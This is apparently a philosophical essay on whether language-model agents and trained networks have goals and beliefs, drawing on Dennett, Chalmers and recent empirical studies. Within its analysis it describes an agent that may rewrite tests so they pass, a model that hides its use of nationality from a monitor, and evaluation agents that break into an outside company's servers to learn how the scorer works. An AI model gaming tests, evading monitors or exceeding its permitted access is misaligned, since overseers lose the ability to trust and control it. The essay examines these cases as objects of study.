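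An engineer could also use the measure to test whether the accounting program pursues working software or only passing tests. If the program can affect the tests only by affecting whether the software works, a theorem by MacDermott and colleagues implies that it scores at least as high for working software as for passing tests, so the measure can't show that it pursues passing tests more strongly. If the program can also rewrite the tests, either score can be higher. The scores aren't up to the engineer once she has chosen these two variables. But if she had measured only the program's commands and let utility depend on them in any way, a program with fixed responses would have received the maximum score even if it never repaired anything.

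## Choosing between physical, design and intentional explanations of trained networks

The engineer who scores the accounting program for different goals compares each goal with random guessing, but Dennett's test is whether attributing beliefs and desires to the program works better than explaining it by its physical makeup or its design. Dennett devised these three stances for machines whose instructions people had written. Nobody writes the instructions in a trained network, which changes what we can explain with each stance.

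### A network that nobody programmed

A Go policy network like AlphaGo's takes a board position and gives a probability for each of the board's 361 points, without trying out any continuations. Engineers can train it to predict strong human players' moves, then have it play against itself and reward it for winning.

The engineers know every weight in the network. Taking the physical stance strictly would mean tracing the electric currents in the chip, but the weights are enough, because they determine every output and using them requires no assumption about what the network is for. If the network has four million weights and uses each of them once for every point on the board, working out one move takes about 1.4 billion multiplications. A person doing one per second without stopping would need about 46 years.

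The physical stance can predict a network's individual moves, since a computer can run a copy of the network in a fraction of a second. But the copy only shows what the network will play in a position that someone has already entered. It doesn't show which kinds of position an opponent should avoid, or what the network's good moves have in common. Like the Martian who predicts the stockbroker's every finger movement, someone who relies on the copy can predict each move without seeing the pattern.

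The design stance gives more general predictions. Engineers chose the network's architecture, its training games and the algorithm that adjusts its weights, so they can predict that it will do as much calculation for an easy move as for a hard one, and that it will probably play worst in positions unlike any in its training. They can't predict its next move this way, because the weights came from training and no engineer decided what any of them should do. By contrast, the chess computers of 1971 ran programs that someone could in principle read, and a programmer had written every instruction for a reason.

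Someone who uses the design stance also assumes that nothing is broken. If an alarm clock doesn't ring, a part has failed. But when a Go network misjudges a group of stones, its weights are still exactly as training left them, so a broken part can't explain the mistake.

Knowing what training rewarded is of limited help in choosing between these explanations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that a language model's goal is to reduce its training loss, because evolution favors animals that spread their genes, yet animals seek food, safety and mates. The same doubt applies to the Go network. Training on human games rewards it for predicting experts, who are usually trying to win, so "it plays what an expert would play" and "it wants to win" mostly predict the same moves. An experimenter could look for positions in which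 experts habitually make a losing move. If the network makes that move too, the design-level description predicts it better. A network with the same architecture, trained on thousands of games against itself, might avoid the move, and then the intentional description would predict its moves better.

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that neither the physical nor the design stance is enough for large language models, because their text is in practice indistinguishable from a person's and because thinking about graphics cards and network layers hardly helps anyone who wants a useful answer. The first reason doesn't settle which stance best predicts the text. The second is good, with a small qualification. A user who knows when a model's training data end can predict mistakes about later events. But if she asks the accounting program to repair the payroll module, she will predict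 what it does by assuming that it has understood her and is trying to do what she asked.

### The interpretivist case for language models

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretivism to AI systems in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to their summary of the view, quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it is rational and has them. This criterion determines when a system has one belief rather than another, but it doesn't specify how accurate the predictions must be.

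*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) makes the case for language-model agents with an example from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is a program that starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and records its observations in a file. A language model rates the importance of these entries, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the next day, which the program can revise if something unexpected happens.

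One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The resident met everyone else in town, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal, little connects these conversations or explains why a party gradually took shape.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach the same verdict from dispositionalism, the theory that beliefs and desires are tendencies to act. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Neither theory requires any particular structure inside the system, and they accept that, on many versions of both, much simpler programs also have beliefs and desires. They note that interpretivists such as Dennett exclude thermometers by requiring that ascribing beliefs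 explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does.

We can check whether the party meets this condition. A programmer could say that the resident's description contained a line about a party, that the program passed this line to the language model, and that the model wrote a plan. This is a true explanation from the design stance, but it doesn't explain why the plan contained invitations and not a poem about Valentine's Day. To explain that, she would probably have to say that the model writes what someone who wanted to give a party would do, which refers to the desire again. She could still insist that the desire belongs to an imaginary host the model is describing, not to the program.

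### Quasi-beliefs and what has them

Most philosophers don't think that being easy to interpret is enough for having beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers proposes a vocabulary for discussing language models without settling that question. He says the systems we talk to can be understood as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that something is the case if we can interpret its behavior, by an appropriate scheme, as believing it (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Interpretivists define belief in the same words, but Chalmers uses the definition only to stipulate what "quasi-belief" means, not as a theory of belief. He calls the resulting view quasi-interpretivism.

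Two engineers who disagree about whether the accounting program believes anything can therefore agree that it quasi-believes the bug is in the tax module, and predict that it will open that module next. According to Chalmers, a system can have quasi-beliefs without having any mental states. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them too, since we can interpret it as believing that the apartment has a certain shape and wanting to cover the floor.

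As Congdon explains, Chalmers considers four things that the quasi-beliefs could belong to:

- The model is a set of numbers, which do nothing until a computer runs them.
- A particular piece of hardware runs the model, but it handles many people's conversations at once, and one conversation can move between machines.
- A virtual instance is a continuing run of the model, whichever machines carry it out. But a company can switch models in the middle of a conversation without seeming to replace whoever the user was talking to.
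- A thread is a series of processing steps in which each step receives the history of the conversation so far, and so in effect remembers the steps before it.

Chalmers identifies the quasi-agent with the thread. On this view, a company that runs five copies of the accounting program on separate tasks has five quasi-agents, even if they all use the same weights. A quasi-agent remains the same one if the company moves it to a newer model and passes on the full record of its work.

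Congdon doubts that threads are so unified. He suggests that one could switch between two companies' models at every token and still expect coherent text, so he thinks that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of single tokens. But Chalmers's definition requires only that each step receive the history, so two alternating models could satisfy it.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters with minds emerge from the interaction between a user and a model, much as characters emerge when several people play Dungeons & Dragons together. It rejects the views that the user is merely playing a solitary game of pretense and that a model with a mind is simulating a character without one. Its argument is harder to apply to the accounting program, which works for five hours without interacting with anyone.

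Congdon thinks the notion of a quasi-belief isn't informative enough. Weizenbaum's program ELIZA quasi-wants to know more about the person typing, and much of Chalmers's argument would work just as well with ELIZA in place of GPT-5. Requiring an intentional explanation to predict better than physical and design explanations would exclude ELIZA, because anyone who reads its short program can predict it better than someone who thinks it is curious. By contrast, nobody can predict a language model by reading its weights. This doesn't settle whether language models have real beliefs, but Chalmers introduced the term "quasi-belief" to set that question aside. Someone who announced as a discovery that language models have *only* quasi-beliefs would be misusing his definition.

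Another critic, DeVita, argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism ascribes mental states to artificial systems that don't have them. *AI and World Models* goes further and locates the intelligence of AI in people's interpretation of its outputs. But an interpretivist doesn't need to find beliefs inside the model. She needs an interpretation that predicts what the model does next, and its success depends on the model as well as the interpreter. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a middle position. It argues that our everyday habit of ascribing mental states gives us a reason to ascribe undemanding ones, such as belief and desire, to language models, though further evidence could override that reason. It urges more caution about consciousness.

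### Testing whether beliefs predict new answers

Smolin and Wilder looked for such evidence. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three fields. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case the researchers collected sixteen answers. Some were probability estimates, and the rest were decisions, such as whether to vote a player out.

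They then supposed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all sixteen answers. They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict others. The test would be empty if z could relate to the answers in any way at all, because one number can encode any behavior. So they required that a higher degree of belief always make the matching action more likely. In their strictest tests they used the rule

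logit P(act) = α + β (logit z − logit τ),

where logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and τ is the probability above which acting is worthwhile. The number β says how sharply the model's choices change at that point, and α shifts all of them in one direction.

For example, a bet that wins 2 points if the player is the werewolf and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking if the chance is above one third. If α is 0 and β is 3, a model takes the bet about 89 percent of the time when its degree of belief is 0.5 and about 23 percent of the time when it is 0.25.

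The same choice can also be worded as an instruction to act above a certain probability, or as a statement of how much worse a missed werewolf is than a false accusation. Smolin and Wilder fitted the rule to two of the three wordings and predicted answers to the third. They did the same with the three fields, and also combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the predictions almost perfectly ranked cases where the model acted above cases where it didn't, and they accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which also reacted more to the wording. These models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was worded as a bet.

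This is good evidence that a belief can be more than a summary of answers already given, at least for the stronger models. Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two hidden numbers instead of one, and it didn't predict detectably better. But they didn't test the beliefs against a rival account of the models' design. In the strictest tests, the instructions also told the model which results were good and how good they were, so the researchers had to work out only what the model believed, not what it wanted. Each test was a single decision about a yes-or-no question, which is very different from a five-hour search for a bug. As Smolin and Wilder say, a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

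They also investigated what the beliefs belong to. They had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about the same case, and asked for several probability estimates after each passage. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which passage came before them. Estimates made after one passage still helped predict a model's decisions after another, but estimates made after the same passage as the decision usually helped more. So Chalmers's threads differ in what they quasi-believe, but threads that share a model also have much in common.

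### Cases that nobody has observed

The task changes little in the transfer from kidney disease to Werewolf, even though the subject changes a lot. People who worry about AI often need to predict behavior that differs much more from what has been observed. They fear that a system that has behaved well so far will do something new and harmful once it has more power, because it has the wrong goal.

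Interpretivism seems of little help here. If having a goal just means that we can predict the system's behavior from the goal, the goal doesn't explain why those predictions will still hold in circumstances unlike any we have seen. The interpretation may fit every case observed so far, but none of those cases was a catastrophe. On this objection, interpretivists may be right about what people mean by "agent", but the case for AI risk has to rest on something else, such as facts about the mechanism, trends in how systems behave, or the kinds of solution training tends to produce.

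An interpretivist can reply that a good interpretation has to predict new cases as well as old ones. Finding one requires assumptions about how the network came to work as it does. Those assumptions explain why the system behaves like an agent even in unfamiliar conditions, but they don't change what we mean by calling it an agent.

This reply seems right about the meaning of the word. Calling a vase fragile means roughly that it would break if dropped, and we can mean that without knowing about its molecules. But the objection is right about the evidence. Suppose the Go network has won ten thousand games, none of which contained a large ring of stones. "It wants to win" and "It makes shapes that led to wins in training" both fit all of those games, but only the first predicts that the network will defend such a ring when one is in danger. If the network then lets the ring die, an interpretivist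 can consistently say that the first description was never the best one, because it was wrong about a possible case. But nobody could have learned that from the record. An engineer who wanted to know in advance would have had to test rings or find out how the network recognizes a group in danger.

### Belief, pretense and reflex

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept Dennett's approach for practical purposes. But they think that the beliefs and goals of current language models are hard to determine, and that the evidence may not always favor one interpretation over another.

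They use what they call the intentional triad of beliefs, desires and actions to explain the difficulty. If we know two of these, we can often infer the third. We are fairly sure what animals want, so we can work out what they believe from what they do. If a dog ignores a covered bowl of food, it probably doesn't know the food is there. With a language model, we are often unsure about both beliefs and desires, and many combinations of the two fit the same action.

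In one example from Smith and colleagues, a prompt from a test of honesty tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents. The president has heard of a possible breach and asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, which the test would count as dishonest. But it also described its own rigid posture and expressionless face, as a novelist might. Perhaps it believed the president was real and wanted to deceive him, or perhaps it thought it had been asked for a scene in a story and wanted to write a good one. When they asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. That supports the second interpretation, although the question itself may have prompted that guess.

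A different prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming this. By contrast, after a prompt from the honesty test, Gemini almost always went back to calling itself Gemini if they told it to stop role-playing. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same lasting effect as telling it that it was Qwen. They conclude that the plain statement probably changed what the model believed about itself.

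Congdon also objects that a single instruction to play a villain reverses a model's quasi-beliefs at once. He concludes that attributing them describes a context-dependent prediction rather than a psychological state. But if Smith and colleagues are right, some prompts give a model a role and others give it a belief, and the difference shows when someone asks the model to stop. An interpreter who looked only at the villain's lines would miss that difference.

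It can also be unclear whether any belief or desire is behind a behavior. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a dog whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is plainly skeptical, the second, simpler explanation is more likely.

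Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a language model that summarized loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. An intentional explanation is that it was hiding its reasons from the monitor. It may instead have had no aim concerning the monitor, and training had strengthened harsher wording for some applicants, which is a design explanation. They expect the design explanation to be correct because the task was so narrow, but they think it would take an investigation to find out. Investigators could, for example, tell the model that nobody is monitoring its summaries and see whether it starts to mention nationality.

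Systems that act through tools are easier to interpret in one respect, because their actions can contradict their reports. If the accounting program reports that it never edits the tests and then edits one, we have some evidence against the report. But Smith and colleagues warn that behavior outside controlled tests has more possible explanations.

### What a design-level explanation would add

Suppose a hundred agents, all running on the same model, take part in an evaluation of hacking skills, and sixty of them break into an outside company's servers. Investigators read the agents' logs and conclude that the intruders mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

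This explanation takes the intentional stance, and it is more specific than saying that the agents wanted a high score. Agents that want to understand the scorer have no reason to break in if their instructions already include its rules, while agents that want the answers still do. The two explanations also suggest different precautions, since publishing the rules might prevent only the first kind of attack.

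The investigators should still be cautious about the motive. The agents' written reasoning is evidence of their aims, but Smith and colleagues note that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the behavior. The agents may also have had different aims from one another.

An explanation from the design stance would start with how the developers trained the model. Perhaps they rewarded it for its scores on many automatically graded tasks, and this strengthened a habit of investigating whatever did the grading. If so, engineers could use this explanation to predict which other tasks would trigger the habit and to identify which part of the training to change, which they couldn't do from the model's motive alone.

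Such an explanation might also help account for the forty agents that didn't attack. All hundred run on the same model, so a desire belonging to the model as a whole wouldn't explain why only some attacked, but what each agent had read beforehand might. An interpretivist who follows Chalmers could use the same facts, because on Chalmers's view each thread has its own quasi-beliefs.

The two kinds of explanation compete only if the habit was a fixed response. The agents would then have gone through the same steps even when they could learn nothing about the scorer that way, and saying that they wanted to understand it would be misleading. If they tried other routes when one was closed, and would have stopped once they understood the scorer, the training explains how they came to have that aim, much as evolution explains why animals look for food. Evaluators could test this by repeating the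 evaluation in a closed simulation, giving the agents the scorer's rules in the instructions, and counting how many still tried to break in.

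## Whether behavior alone can show a goal or internals must be examined

Evaluators test an explanation without looking inside the network when they give the agents the scorer's rules and count how many still try to break in. Such tests work only if they can separate a goal from other influences on behavior, such as ability. If the accounting program leaves a bug in place, it may not have tried very hard, or it may have done its best but be bad at finding bugs.

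### Separating effort from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a system uses the abilities it has to achieve a goal that someone gives it. They test a model's abilities on small separate tasks, work out how well it would do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compare this with what it actually does:

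goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to stack the two tallest of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 centimeters high. The best tower is 18 centimeters, and choosing blocks at random gives 16 on average. The model would average 17.8 if it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is its only task. It actually averages 17, which is 1 centimeter better than random out of a possible 1.8, so it scores 1 / 1.8 = 0.56. A clumsier model that could average at most 17 would score 1 for the same towers.

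The experiments took place in a text-based world of three to five blocks, where each measurement has a typical error of 10 percent. There were four tasks:

- build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height;
- divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible, and just state the answer;
- build those two towers, although one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes appears;
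- do the same without knowing the heights.

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks, in March and April 2025. Most of these models, which are now several generations old, did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Fewer measurements make errors more likely. Someone who measures a 9-centimeter block and a 10-centimeter block once each will misorder them about 23 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent if she averages nine measurements of each. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a remark that it should probably measure again, but it started building after measuring every block only once.

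The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly also in a test where a tower collapses and the model can either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just about the task. Ability doesn't explain the score, since GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to specification but no better than the others when it also had to plan them.

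However, the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, and a model that skimps on measuring could be pursuing those goals fully. The researchers also have to assume that models try harder on the small tasks. If a model is careless there too, its abilities look worse than they are, and its score goes up. An engineer could use the method to find out that the accounting program isn't using its full abilities, but not to find out what it is doing instead.

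### Two theorems about what behavior reveals

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that there are limits to what anyone can learn about an agent by watching it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, summarize the result as showing that differences between the agent's model of the world and the real world restrict inferences about goals, as do changes that take the agent outside familiar conditions. Suppose the accounting program never touches the company's archive. Its goal may be to leave the archive alone, or it may believe that it has no access. As long as it really has no access, both explanations predict the same behavior, so nobody can tell from the log what it will do if an administrator grants access.

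A second theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works, and that an observer can recover this world model from the agent's policy alone. The model is an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment will move to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.

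The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals and can include alternatives, such as repairing a machine step by step or finding an engineer and telling her it is broken. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

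The observer gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and sees which one it pursues. Suppose a machine starts 30 percent of the time when a robot pulls a lever. The robot can either press a green button and then get more than two starts in ten pulls, or press a red button and then get at most two. The probability of more than two starts is 62 percent, so a perfectly competent robot presses green. If the dividing line moves from two starts to three, the probability of at most three is 65 percent, so the robot presses red. The observer can infer from this switch that the machine starts about three times in ten, without seeing it start or asking the robot about probabilities.

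In general, the error in the recovered model is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability. For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 if n is 11 and 0.07 if n is 101. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could must know this probability to within 0.07 if n is 1,001. Rare events are different. If P is 0.001 and n is 101, the error can be almost five times P itself, so a competent agent may know very little about them. Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can't recover anything useful from an agent that cares only about the very next state, because such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work.

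The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, and that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and rules that never change. It does not depend on how engineers built or trained the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to hidden information and randomness.

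The theorem is of limited help in identifying an agent's goals because the observer must already know them. She assumes that the agent is competent at those goals and works out from this what it knows. The theorem also covers few of our five cases. A thermostat accepts different temperatures but can't follow a sequence of sub-goals, and a game-playing network with frozen weights always plays to win the same game. Only the language-model agent takes on a wide range of tasks, and nobody has shown that it is competent at all the strange bets the proof requires.

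The theorem also doesn't show how an agent chooses its actions. Richens and colleagues recover the world model from the policy, so an enormous lookup table with the same policy would contain the same world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" has become ambiguous, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that intelligent machines could do without internal models and use the world itself as their model. The theorem is a good reason to think that a general agent must learn facts about its environment, but it leaves open whether the agent uses an internal model when it chooses.

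### Looking inside a model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues studied the behavior and internals of the language model GPT-OSS-20B together. OpenAI has published the model's weights, so anyone can record its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text. They had the model navigate mazes drawn in text characters, one step at a time, with the whole maze in view. It tried each of 300 mazes ten times. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floor to dense walls.

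The model chose fewer optimal moves as the mazes got larger and denser, which could be due to limited ability. So the researchers also tested it on mazes they had mirrored, rotated or transposed, or in which they had swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't affect the difficulty, and none made a statistically significant difference to its performance. A model that simply tended to move toward the lower right would have done much worse when the goal was in the upper left.

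In later mazes with a key and a locked door blocking the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71 percent compared with 76 percent).

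Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained how keys open doors and stressed that the model must get the key first if a door blocks the way. We can't tell from the moves alone whether the model wanted the key, thought it might need it, or moved toward it out of something like habit.

To look for beliefs and plans, the researchers trained probes. A probe is a small separate network that learns to predict some fact from another network's activations. One probe received activations from the end of the prompt, together with the coordinates of a square, and had to say whether the square was a wall, open floor, the goal or the model's own position. Others had to predict the model's next moves or its distance from the goal. The researchers repeated this with activations from the end of the model's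 written reasoning:

| What the probe had to predict | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is in each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| The next move (guessing gives 25%) | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Distance to the goal | 3.2 steps off on average | 2.7 steps off on average |

The decoded maps were blurry, with the probe labeling several neighboring squares as the goal, though its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the true position. Probes decoded sequences of five or more moves better before reasoning than after it, but even before reasoning they got only 7 percent of five-move sequences entirely right. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the maze to the next step.

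They also asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given the decoded map. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right for the decoded one, which is how a goal-directed but confused agent would behave. But among moves that were wrong for the decoded maze, 61 to 87 percent were right in the real one, depending on maze size, and at every size the model's moves fitted the real maze at least slightly better. If the model were steering by the decoded map, we would expect its moves to fit that map better. The researchers reply that a single best guess about each position ignores the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several possible positions, the decoded maps fitted better than the real maze. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as right, so this is weak support.

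A probe can show that information is present in a system, but not that the system uses it. A tree's rings carry information about past rainfall, for example, but the tree doesn't use that information to grow. To test for use, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behavior changes. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations from one maze with activations from a maze in which the goal or the model's position was different. When they replaced one layer at a time, the model's move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Replacing all the layers at once did change it, though only at certain points in the text the model was processing, according to the main text, or always, according to the appendix. Either way, replacing the activations in every layer is much like showing the model a different maze, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the map the probe decoded to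 choose its moves.

### What makes a state a goal

This kind of test succeeded with a network trained on moves in Othello. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes how researchers used probes to read the state of the board from the network's activations. They then changed a pattern that meant "black tile on e4" to one that meant "white tile on e4", and the network's moves became more appropriate to a white tile. This is better evidence of a belief about the board than anything in the maze experiment, because the activations both carry the information and affect the network's moves.

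Chalmers wants to go further and explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. He calls this propositional interpretability. Finding which concepts are active in a network isn't enough. If "delete" and "accounts" are both active in the accounting program, it could be planning to delete the accounts or taking care not to. Even if we knew that the program was representing the deletion of the accounts, the representation could be a goal, a prediction or a supposition.

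His long-term aim is "thought logging", which means building a system that lists another system's attitudes as they occur. Part of a log for the accounting program might look like this:

- Goal: the tests pass.
- Judgment (probability 0.8): the fault is in the tax module.
- Goal: open the tax module.
- Action: open the tax module.

Nobody can produce such a log yet. To train a probe, researchers need examples whose answers they already know. They know where the tiles are on an Othello board, but they have no independent list of a model's goals. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it isn't a reliable log. Another method is to edit a model and see what changes. Researchers altered one so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name, though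 someone who believed the tower was in Rome probably would. Chalmers expects the work to take decades. He also says a thermostat has goals in a broad sense, so even a complete log would not settle whether a system is an agent in a more demanding sense.

Friedman and Duede (2026) reply in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that we can't tell which attitude an internal state is without watching what the system does in many contexts. They distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for practical purposes. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Both states have the same content and guide action, so a probe could easily give the same result for each. But belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. If the accounting program relies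 on last year's tax rates and checks them only when someone mentions a large fine, it had probably accepted the rates without believing them.

Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. When a language model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find a representation of the word it will end on. This may not be an intention, because a rival rhyme keeps influencing the line, and intending something normally involves committing to it. They answer that people often carry out one plan while keeping another available. To tell whether the model has an intention, one would have to see how it behaves when its first choice becomes impossible.

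Their argument shows that we need behavior to interpret internal evidence, but not that behavior alone is enough. An engineer can't test the accounting program in every situation that matters. If she has identified a state by its effects in many tests, and can show by intervening on it that it produces those effects, she has much more reason to expect the same effects in situations she hasn't tested than the log alone would give her.

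### The case against both methods

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from a system's behavior or from its internals.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with the mouse that MacDermott and colleagues used to illustrate maximum entropy goal-directedness, and replace the cheese with a black hole. Whichever way the mouse goes, it ends up in the hole, so a mouse that wants to get there behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard think that MacDermott and colleagues may solve this problem by giving a zero score to outcomes a system can't affect, but only under some ways of modeling the mouse's choices. The example proves little, though, because the mouse's movements in this grid are no evidence about what it wants, and a good measure should find none. A grid where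 the mouse can avoid the hole could provide such evidence.

A harder problem is how specifically to describe a goal. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, it may want that piece or any cheese, now or at some point, or it may just want to stop being hungry. We can add one more condition to any description of a goal and get a slightly different goal that fits the same behavior. Experimenters can test some of these differences, for instance by swapping the cheese for another kind, but there are too many possible descriptions to test them all.

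Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that watch each other. If the first moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether this is a bluff, which depends on what the first expects the second to think. The calculations soon become unmanageable, but Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this doesn't mean there is nothing to measure, because "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence".

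They think looking inside a system doesn't help, because different systems can pursue the same goal by entirely different mechanisms. A goal can also depend on things outside the system. For example, a mouse might be searching for cheese even though it registers only that it is looking for something yellow. They also cite a study in which mice's brains tracked progress through a task instead of representing a particular goal, so someone looking for the goal there might not find it.

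Here Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticize a method that Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera proposed in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether it had been trained with sparse or dense feedback, and took sparse feedback as the mark of a goal-directed system. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the classifiers learn from examples without an exact definition of goal-directedness, so it is hard to check whether they generalize correctly. This objection is fair, because the classifiers might detect a side effect of the training that has nothing to do with goals.

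Their own experiment is less convincing. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, gave the networks' weights to a probe, and found that the probe could only guess which task each network had learned. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly. But they used raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used activations. One could also probably identify each network's task by running it on examples of both and seeing which it sorts correctly. Since the weights determine how it sorts them, they contained the information and the probe failed to extract it. It is also doubtful that a network that only sorts points has a goal at all.

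Most of these arguments show only that goal-directedness is hard to measure. The conclusion that it isn't objective depends more on a further premise, which Rajcic and Søgaard take from Dennett. They argue that if several interpretations can predict a system equally well in different contexts, a measurement shows only how well the system fits the model someone has chosen. This may be true, but the person who chose the model does not decide how well the system fits it.

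Granularity shows that some questions about goals have no answer. A mouse that can't tell two kinds of mozzarella apart doesn't want one rather than the other. But mountains exist even though nobody can say exactly where one ends. In the same way, the accounting program can be trying to get the tests to pass even if nothing settles whether it wants this on one particular server or on any server.

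## Whether agency is real if the lower levels show only mechanism

Many people would say the accounting program is only a next-token predictor and not an agent, so there is no need to ask exactly what it wants. It multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers, to get a probability for each possible next token. Every edit and command in its five hours of work came out of that calculation.

### What a language model "really" does

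Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives a careful early version of the argument from mechanism. A developer types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan says that in an important sense the developer has asked which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of published text, rather than who walked on the Moon. The model does the same thing when it completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and only the people reading can tell that one completion states a fact and the other doesn't. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is.

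Shanahan thinks it is a category mistake to say that the bare model has beliefs, but not to say that the whole system built around it does. He thinks a simple question-answering system still has no beliefs, because it can't check what it says against the world and correct itself. He is less troubled by saying that a system has beliefs if it forms hypotheses about a picture, checks them, and retrains itself not to repeat its mistakes.

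The accounting program does some of this. It guesses that the fault is in the tax module, edits the module, runs the tests, and drops the guess if they still fail. Shanahan would probably want more, since he thinks people learn to use words like "true" by sharing a world with other speakers. But his objection would apply to the whole program, and it doesn't follow from the fact that one part predicts tokens.

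Shanahan has since distanced himself further from the word "only". In 2023, he and two colleagues suggested describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can attribute beliefs to the character without attributing them to the model. In a note from late 2024, he wrote that readers had wrongly taken the 2022 paper to be reductionist, and that he was concerned with how we use words, not with metaphysics. The paper has a footnote to this effect. When Shanahan asks whether something "really" has beliefs, he means whether we would still want to use the word "beliefs" once we knew more about how the thing works.

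### The same argument about people

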